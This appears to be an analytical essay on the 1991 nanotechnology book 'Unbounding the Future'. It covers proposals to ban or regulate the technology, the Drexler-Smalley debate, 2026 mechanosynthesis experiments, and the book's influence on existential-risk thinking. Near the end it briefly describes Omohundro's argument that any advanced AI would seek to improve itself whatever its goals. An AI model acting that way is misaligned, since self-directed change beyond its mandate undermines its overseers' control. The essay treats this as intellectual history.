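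Things go well only in the cooperative story, in which Europe, Japan and the United States still have a large stake in one another's prosperity. Much of this success comes from open research. Scientists publish their methods and compete for prestige, so the classified programmes lag behind. Countries that develop the technology together can also see what their partners are doing, which the authors call automatic "mutual inspection". This matters because planners in the arms race have to prepare for whatever a rival might be able to do. The democracies hold a decisive lead and use Cold War export controls to keep critical technology from the remaining dictators, while trading freely among themselves.

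Open publication would undermine export controls. In the suppression story, the laws fail partly because methods have been published, and a dictator's chemists can read the same journals. The authors had also argued that export controls would do little against a country that could make everything it needed. They could still consistently support controls that work only until such a country gets its first good assemblers, but those controls would not be useful for long. The authors also don't say how a country outside the club would respond to its rivals sharing a technology with such obvious military uses, though it might start the race that the club was meant to prevent.

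The authors say that the scenarios are not predictions. They are not evidence either, since the authors chose how each one ends. The scenarios are useful for showing how one event could lead to another, and the point about commercial secrecy is a good one. But they leave out some obvious possibilities, such as a ban that merely delays the technology, or a cooperative group in which one member cheats. In the suppression story, legislators act only after primitive assemblers exist, so it illustrates why a late ban might fail but is little help in judging an early one.

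### Relinquishment and its critics

The best-known call to stop came in 2000 from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a cover story for *Wired* magazine, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, reported that he raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily relinquish research in these areas. Jackson (2000), in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*, quoted him as saying, "I won't work on nanotechnology." He also wanted enforcement, and The Register (2000) reported that he suggested a verification regime like the one for biological weapons.

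Joy explained his reasons to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. He said that something that copies itself can spread like flu, far beyond the original act, whereas a bomb does its damage once. The new technologies were also becoming a matter of computing, so in time almost anybody would be able to use them. He worried less about a film-style megalomaniac than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. He didn't think defences would solve the problem, because "defense has to be perfect" and stop every virus, including unknown ones.

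That last point is a basic objection to the 1991 plan, because if defence can never be good enough, regulation buys time for something that will not work. But relinquishment also fails if one determined group carries on. Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against them and then ran a very large secret programme, much as one would expect from the authors' argument. Joy later moved some way towards their position. *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006) reports that by 2006 his message was to limit access to dangerous information and technologies, and a limited assembler is one way of doing that.

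Some of Joy's critics repeated the case from 1991. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Don't Count Society Out*, by contrast, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) thought that Joy could find nothing to slow the technology because he was looking only at the technology itself. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted household nuclear power, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about a hundred were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Forecasters had failed to foresee the costs, protests, regulation and technical problems. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and campaigners turned against it.

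Brown and Duguid also argued that replicators would start out weak and depend on special surroundings, which people could control. Like the book, they relied on Merkle for this argument, which again barely covers machines deliberately designed to survive outdoors. They mainly proposed that people put as much energy into inventing institutions as they put into new technology. They pointed to the bodies Americans founded in the early twentieth century and to the nuclear agencies of the 1950s.

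Brown and Duguid's examples also count against the authors' claim that nanotechnology was inevitable "for all practical purposes". Public opposition to modified food slowed a profitable technology, and Brown and Duguid do not describe research moving into secret military laboratories. The authors could answer that armies have little use for modified maize. That is reasonable, but it means the secrecy argument depends on how governments judge a technology's military value and does not apply to bans in general.

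### What a lawyer and a physicist proposed

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds compared three futures: prohibition, confinement to the military, and modest regulation with plenty of civilian research. He found four problems with prohibition. A narrow definition of nanotechnology would miss most of the relevant work, while a broad one would cover chip making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could easily hide their work, because their tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Approving every borderline project would require a large bureaucracy. Finally, the ban would have to be perfect, since a few projects in rogue states could do as much harm as unrestricted research, and nobody else would be equipped to respond.

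That last claim is too strong. Reynolds imagines a ban that stops 99.999 percent of research and still prevents nothing, but the remaining 0.001 percent would surely take much longer to succeed, if it succeeded at all. The points about definition and concealment are better, and they fill a gap in the 1991 argument, which includes little about what a ban would forbid.

The United States had tried to confine nuclear research to the military, and its law made some ideas secret from the moment anyone had them. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission asking for a safe because he thought his private calculations had produced classified information. The letter caused turmoil because he had no security clearance and it was illegal for him to possess his own results. Reynolds expected such rules to work even worse for nanotechnology, since far more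 people had the knowledge and experiments were easier to start.

Reynolds preferred the example of genetic engineering. In 1974 scientists called for a moratorium on certain experiments that might create deadly microbes, and researchers generally observed it until a 1975 conference drew up detailed guidelines. These became official rules for federally funded work, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. This history supports the authors' preference for open civilian research, but it also shows that a narrow, temporary halt can work when the scientists themselves want it. The authors considered only a general ban. Genetic engineering is a better model for preventing accidents than for preventing abuse, because professional norms do little to restrain people who reject them. Reynolds, citing the 1991 book, called abuse the real problem. He also proposed licences, export controls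 and built-in safeguards, but admitted that determined offenders could evade licensing and that export controls would work less well than they do for nuclear weapons.

In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005) began with the military danger. Once countries had deployed weapons such as hydrogen bombs and multiple-warhead missiles, they had found it very hard to agree on reducing them. Altmann therefore wanted governments to assess a military technology and agree on limits before anyone deployed it. He asked whether such a technology would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make surprise attack or an arms race more likely, or endanger people or society in peacetime.

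Altmann proposed that governments ban nearly all mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, civilian and military, with exceptions for uses such as surgery and searching collapsed buildings. They would also ban guns without metal parts and, if possible, armed robots that work without a human crew. The bans would begin at the development stage, and inspectors would visit sites with magnifying equipment. Altmann thought that terrorists were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would have to get them from states that had, so limits on those states would also restrict terrorists, even though they had not signed any treaty. The United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so he thought it could hold back for a considerable time without falling behind.

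Altmann offers a serious alternative to banning research or guiding it, because he would forbid particular weapons and leave most research alone. He dismissed what Drexler and the Foresight Institute had written about arms control as "short and superficial". That is a little harsh on the book, which does explain why joint research would help countries trust one another, but it names no weapon that a treaty should forbid and no inspection that would detect one. Altmann's own plan is incomplete because he set molecular manufacturing aside for lack of space, and his point about terrorists would fail if small groups could obtain general-purpose assemblers. He also conceded that inspections strict enough for very small weapons might be incompatible with the secrecy that armed forces depend on. In the long run he hoped for an international monopoly of legitimate force, which is close to what Bennett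 feared.

### When to write the laws

The authors did not want legislators to start regulating nanotechnology in 1991. They thought broad international regulation would be impossible until the technology existed and people could see its results, because present problems dominate public discussion. In the afterword, they say that "the main task is to spread information". New regulations and lobbying Congress seemed "premature" to them, while including nanotechnology in existing organisations' plans seemed "overdue".

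The authors hoped that by the time nanotechnology arrived, environmental groups would know which uses to promote and which to oppose, unions would have proposals for workers who lost their jobs, and military analysts would have agreed on policies for keeping the peace. They encouraged people with technical training to join the field, since experts have a disproportionate influence on policy. They also thought a few thousand people ready to write five letters each to Congress might one day prevent a disastrous law.

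The afterword also gives general advice on choosing a cause. The authors claimed that 99.9 percent of human effort went into short-term concerns or into long-term plans that ignored the coming technology. They advised anyone who wanted to do the most good to look for an important cause without "a cheering multitude" behind it, where one person's contribution would make a big difference. This is sensible, but a neglected cause is a good choice only if people can do something useful about it. In 1991 the useful work was mostly talking to people, and the authors' last practical suggestion was that readers who liked the book lend it to someone.

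Preparing early and legislating late are compatible, and waiting makes sense because a law written before anyone knows how assemblers work could easily forbid the wrong things. But the authors feared factories that could produce weapons faster than any parliament could pass laws, and they don't say what event should start the drafting. A natural choice would be the first primitive assembler, which they expected to make people take the subject seriously. In their story of the two universities, about a decade passes between that machine and factories that can make almost anything, which would give governments time to do a lot. If the gap were only one year, governments would need drafts ready beforehand, and the authors had advised against writing them yet.

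## How was the book received, and did it shape thinking about existential risk?

Reviewers disagreed about the book's scenarios. Publishers Weekly called the book a "premature sequel" to *Engines of Creation* and estimated that scenarios filled two-thirds of it, most of them "cloying" reports from a future that looks back on the nanotechnology revolution. Its reviewer thought the authors were right to prepare the public, but that they begged at least half of their own questions and did not make the science of 1991 any clearer. Kirkus Reviews found the scenarios sobering and the ethical discussions intriguing, but complained that "extreme oversimplification" of the technical parts might put off anyone educated beyond high school. That criticism is fair, though Drexler published a technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, based on his MIT doctoral thesis, in 1992.

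The Foundation for Economic Education, which promotes free markets, published a longer and warmer review in November 1992. Its reviewer thought the authors "ably demolish" most of the doomsday scenarios but deal less well with abuse. They hardly touch on privacy, and they pass over what would happen to poor countries in the decades when rich ones no longer needed their raw materials or labour. Above all, the reviewer thought they trust international regulators too much. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme, so it seemed "hopelessly naive" to expect anyone to stop weapons that could be built in less space than a school laboratory.

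The reviewer overlooked the authors' warning that someone would eventually escape regulation, and their point that regulation was meant to allow time to develop defences. Iraq is still a real problem for that plan, because rules that fail in the first few years allow very little time. Some of the reviewer's judgements now look wrong. The reviewer scolded the authors for believing in the greenhouse effect and expected that a second industrial revolution might come "within the decade".

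### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known critic of the technology itself was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a class of carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers would need more tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to any finger that held them. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated assemblers.

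Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need to be held individually. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that do much of a cell's chemistry, also work without fingers.

Smalley argued that the comparison posed a dilemma. If an assembler used something like enzymes, it would have to work in water, and it could never make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler chose the second option and described a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer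 would change the conditions or build something else.

In his last letter, Smalley compared controlling a reaction with a robot arm to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that the arm could certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one the designer wanted, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

By the end, they mostly disagreed about the length of that list, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. An essay in The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That may be true, but nobody had built what he proposed either. Freitas and Merkle made a narrower point that still holds. Smalley had declared self-replicating nanobots impossible, but his two objections concern *mechanosynthesis*, the use of mechanical positioning to form chemical bonds, which a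 machine could perform and still be unable to copy itself.

Smalley also believed that talk of distant dangers threatened public support for useful research, while Drexler thought that false reassurance would lead to a backlash. Drexler thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

Experiments have now answered part of the question. In May 2026 a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, reported that it had built small carbon structures by mechanosynthesis. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, but the Ottawa team moved a flat silicon chip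 over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule is a small cage on three legs that carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom, and it serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool.

The operators first knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip's coating to expose the spot where they want the carbon. They strip the iodine from a tool, line the tool up with the spot, switch off the voltage and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon bonds to the silicon on contact. When they pull the chip away, the link between the carbon and the cage usually breaks, leaving the carbon pair on the chip. As Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains, this avoids the "sticky fingers" problem because the carbon starts out as part of the tool, so nothing has to pick it up and release it.

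The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. They also joined new pairs to old ones, producing a four-carbon structure that nobody had reported before. In a longer sequence, they placed eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), comes close to a direct test of Smalley's last letter. The team used the same tool on bare silicon without preparing the spot first. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which is roughly what Smalley predicted. The team then changed the conditions, as Drexler had recommended, and preparing the spot raised the success rate to 93 percent. To remove silicon, the chemists designed a second tool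 with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (−196°C).

Drexler was right that chemists can do precise work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, and that they can correct a bad reaction by redesigning it. But Smalley's list is still short. It contains a few operations on silicon at very low temperatures, and the operators need a fresh tool for each carbon pair. The machine in the book's story of two universities reliably completes 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At a 93 percent success rate per step, a sequence of only 100 steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 2 percent, while the book's machine needed a rate of about one in a million. Correcting mistakes along the way would help, and Blue and colleagues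 report a first version of this, removing stray silicon atoms from the surface.

These experiments resemble the book's Brobdingnag stage, where a large instrument builds one tiny object at a time. No group has built the next machine in the story, a molecule-sized assembler. Automation may make the large instruments more useful in the meantime. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can move individual molecules to build materials.

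### The book's timetable

The authors set their scenarios in a world where nanotechnology arrives in perhaps ten to twenty years, or between about 2001 and 2011. They did not offer this as a firm forecast, but it was much too early. Other people who shared their hopes also gave dates that were too early. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* gives the prediction in *Engines* as thirty years, or 2016. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected molecular assembly to be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. With three years of the decade left, it has done neither. The authors' other estimate, that about a decade would separate the first crude assembler from factories able to make almost anything, remains untested.

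*Unbounding the Future* predicted that horror stories about nanotechnology would frighten even honest governments into secret research. Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000 gave such stories a very large audience, but no crash programme to build assemblers has become public. Governments did spend heavily on nanotechnology in the broad sense. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, put American federal funding at $774 million for 2003. But almost none of the field was working on molecular manufacturing, and only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of building assemblers.

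Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports that Congress replaced a proposed study of molecular manufacturing in the 2003 nanotechnology bill with one of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves. Mark Modzelewski, the NanoBusiness Alliance's spokesman, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

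A secret programme could exist, but it seems more likely that officials believed chemists like Smalley and saw no reason to race to build something they thought impossible. If so, the book's argument about secrecy applies only once a technology looks feasible to the people who advise governments. The results from Ottawa could start to make nanotechnology look feasible to them.

### Who cited the book

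Later writers have used the 1991 book mostly for its picture of what nanotechnology could do. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) mentions its promises of cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and a cleaned-up environment. Reynolds cited it for the claim that abuse is the real problem. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* lists it in passing as one of Drexler's books and does not name Peterson or Pergamit.

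The economist Robin Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, made more use of it. Hanson wanted to find out which economic assumptions produce the dramatic changes that the book and Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* describe, so he added the assumptions one at a time:

1. Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, as computers replaced most specialised signal processors.
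3. Small general-purpose plants, in or near people's homes, do most of the manufacturing.
4. These plants are so cheap and fast that they usually sit idle, like home computers.
5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson attributes the fifth and most radical scenario to the two books. He expects the first country or company to gain a sudden and destabilising advantage only in that scenario, and the size of the advantage would depend on how expensive manufacturing had been just before, how fast the plants could copy themselves and how far ahead the leader was. Each step needs everything before it plus something new, so the dramatic outcomes are the least likely. The list also helps to separate the benefits the book promises from the dangers it describes, because cheap goods need only the fourth assumption. Design, marketing and regulation would then make up most of the price,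 and this is the part the authors said they could not predict. Hanson thanked Peterson, among others, for comments.

The book is much harder to find in the literature on existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) did the most to establish the term. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He ranked the ways extinction might come suddenly, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and accidental grey goo sixth. His reasoning matches that in *Unbounding the Future*: careful engineering can prevent accidents, but it will not stop somebody who wants to do harm.

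The 1991 book does not appear among Bostrom's 104 references. For the claim that malice is a bigger worry than accident, he cited *Engines*, Freitas's paper on runaway replicators and a Foresight briefing, *Accidents, Malice, Progress, and Other Topics*, dated 1987 to 1991. He also took the idea of sealed assembler labs from *Engines*. So the distinction between accident and abuse reached him from Drexler and Peterson's circle through other sources, some of them older than the book.

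Bostrom's main policy idea, *differential technological development*, is also close to the authors' plan to buy time for protective systems. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that defend against them. Like the authors, he thought no ban could be completely effective. But he went further than they did. If a country refused to join a scheme for controlling assemblers, and persuasion failed, he thought other countries might have to use force against it, even before it had attacked anyone. The authors quoted Bennett's warning against an overbearing international regime, so they would probably have been reluctant to agree. The case for force is stronger if a single escaped replicator really could destroy the biosphere, and weaker if war between states is the likelier danger, since a pre-emptive attack might start one.

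The Foresight Institute did more to spread these ideas than the book did. Bostrom presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on Foresight's website, he wondered whether the paper might become a Foresight white paper. His acknowledgements include Freitas, Gubrud, Hanson and Joy.

Foresight's safety guidelines have a similar history. They came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants, according to the Foresight Institute, included Drexler, Merkle and Bennett. All three had contributed to the 1991 book or appeared in it. Yet Freitas and Merkle trace the safeguards first to *Engines*, then to a paper on regulation by David Forrest and years of discussion among Foresight's members, and do not mention *Unbounding the Future*. The draft of June 2000 required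 that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural environment. By 2004 the Foresight Institute was describing factories whose machines would be as harmless outside the system as a light bulb out of its socket. That is very close to the book's point that industry could do without free-living replicators, but Merkle, who had helped to make that point in 1991, also designed the factory layout that the guidelines describe.

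*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, includes a chapter on nanotechnology by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They saw the global danger in molecular manufacturing, not in today's nanoscale materials. Phoenix had already worked with Drexler, so the link to *Unbounding the Future* is again a personal one.

The afterword's advice to look for important causes that few others support resembles effective altruism's later interest in neglected problems, but no source documents a connection. The entry on Drexler on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes him as best known for *Engines* and *Nanosystems*.

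### From replicators to thinking machines

*Engines* warned in 1986 that replicating assemblers and thinking machines both "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". The 1991 book gives artificial intelligence a much smaller part. It asks who should provide for artificial minds and raises the hope that smart machines might shorten the work on defences, but it does not treat the machines themselves as one of the main dangers. *Engines* is therefore the better starting point for tracing this group's concern about AI.

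Foresight continued to discuss the subject. A discussion outline for its Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering included the question of whether people could predict or guide an AI's goals. The suggested approach was to imagine oneself in the AI's place and work out which values it would rationally develop.

The argument was more definite by November 2007, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke at a Foresight meeting. In the talk, which Self-Aware Systems (2007) published, Omohundro considered an AI that chooses whichever actions best serve its goals. Such an AI could change its own design, and a better design would serve its goals better. So any sufficiently advanced AI would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were. Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made this argument a standard part of AI safety.

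Two of the book's three authors also became involved in work on AI risk. Peterson became an adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. Drexler moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, and developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. In this account, advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. Some of the services could develop new ones. The idea resembles the limited assembler, which also makes a powerful technology useful without building a machine that can do everything. It has a similar weakness, because somebody may want the unrestricted version anyway.

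Peterson also wrote *Gaming the Future* with Allison Duettmann and Mark Miller, a computer scientist from the old circle around Salin. They argue that humans and AI systems could cooperate safely through voluntary arrangements, with strong computer security and no single power in charge. *Gaming the Future* is closer to the 1991 book than most AI safety writing, because it treats concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Foresight now gives grants for AI safety research, including work on security and on interactions among multiple AI systems. Nothing indicates that Pergamit took part in any of this.

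### Two critical histories

Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* tells Drexler's story alongside that of Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who campaigned for space colonies and whose ideas Drexler had worked for as a student. McCray uses "visioneers" for people who imagine a technological future and also do some of the engineering for it. Turney's (2013) review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, begins with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that predicted ecological and economic collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century. That study helps to explain the 1991 book, whose "Ordinary Expectations" forecast ends in much the same way and whose technology is meant to provide an escape. Vezina, in a piece also titled *The Visioneers*, describes McCray's history as an account of the successes and pitfalls of science as a social movement. Foresight's conferences, briefings and members' gatherings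 fit that description well, as does an afterword that asks readers to spread the word.

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is more hostile. Becker, an astrophysicist, argues that Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and endless growth rest on weak science and distract from problems people already have. The timetable in *Unbounding the Future* is a good example of the overconfidence he criticizes. But its authors spent two chapters on what could go wrong and denied that technology alone would make the future good, so his criticism applies more to their forecasts than to their politics.

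The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines* around 1990 and was convinced, but by 2004 had stopped believing in its machines. In the notebook page *Nanotechnology* (2026), Shalizi writes that molecular technology has turned out wet, random and chemical, even when developed by people Drexler inspired. Shalizi nevertheless doubts that the real field would have appeared so soon, "or at all", without the mechanical vision. The best evidence for this is Smalley's first letter to Drexler, in which he wrote that reading *Engines* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.
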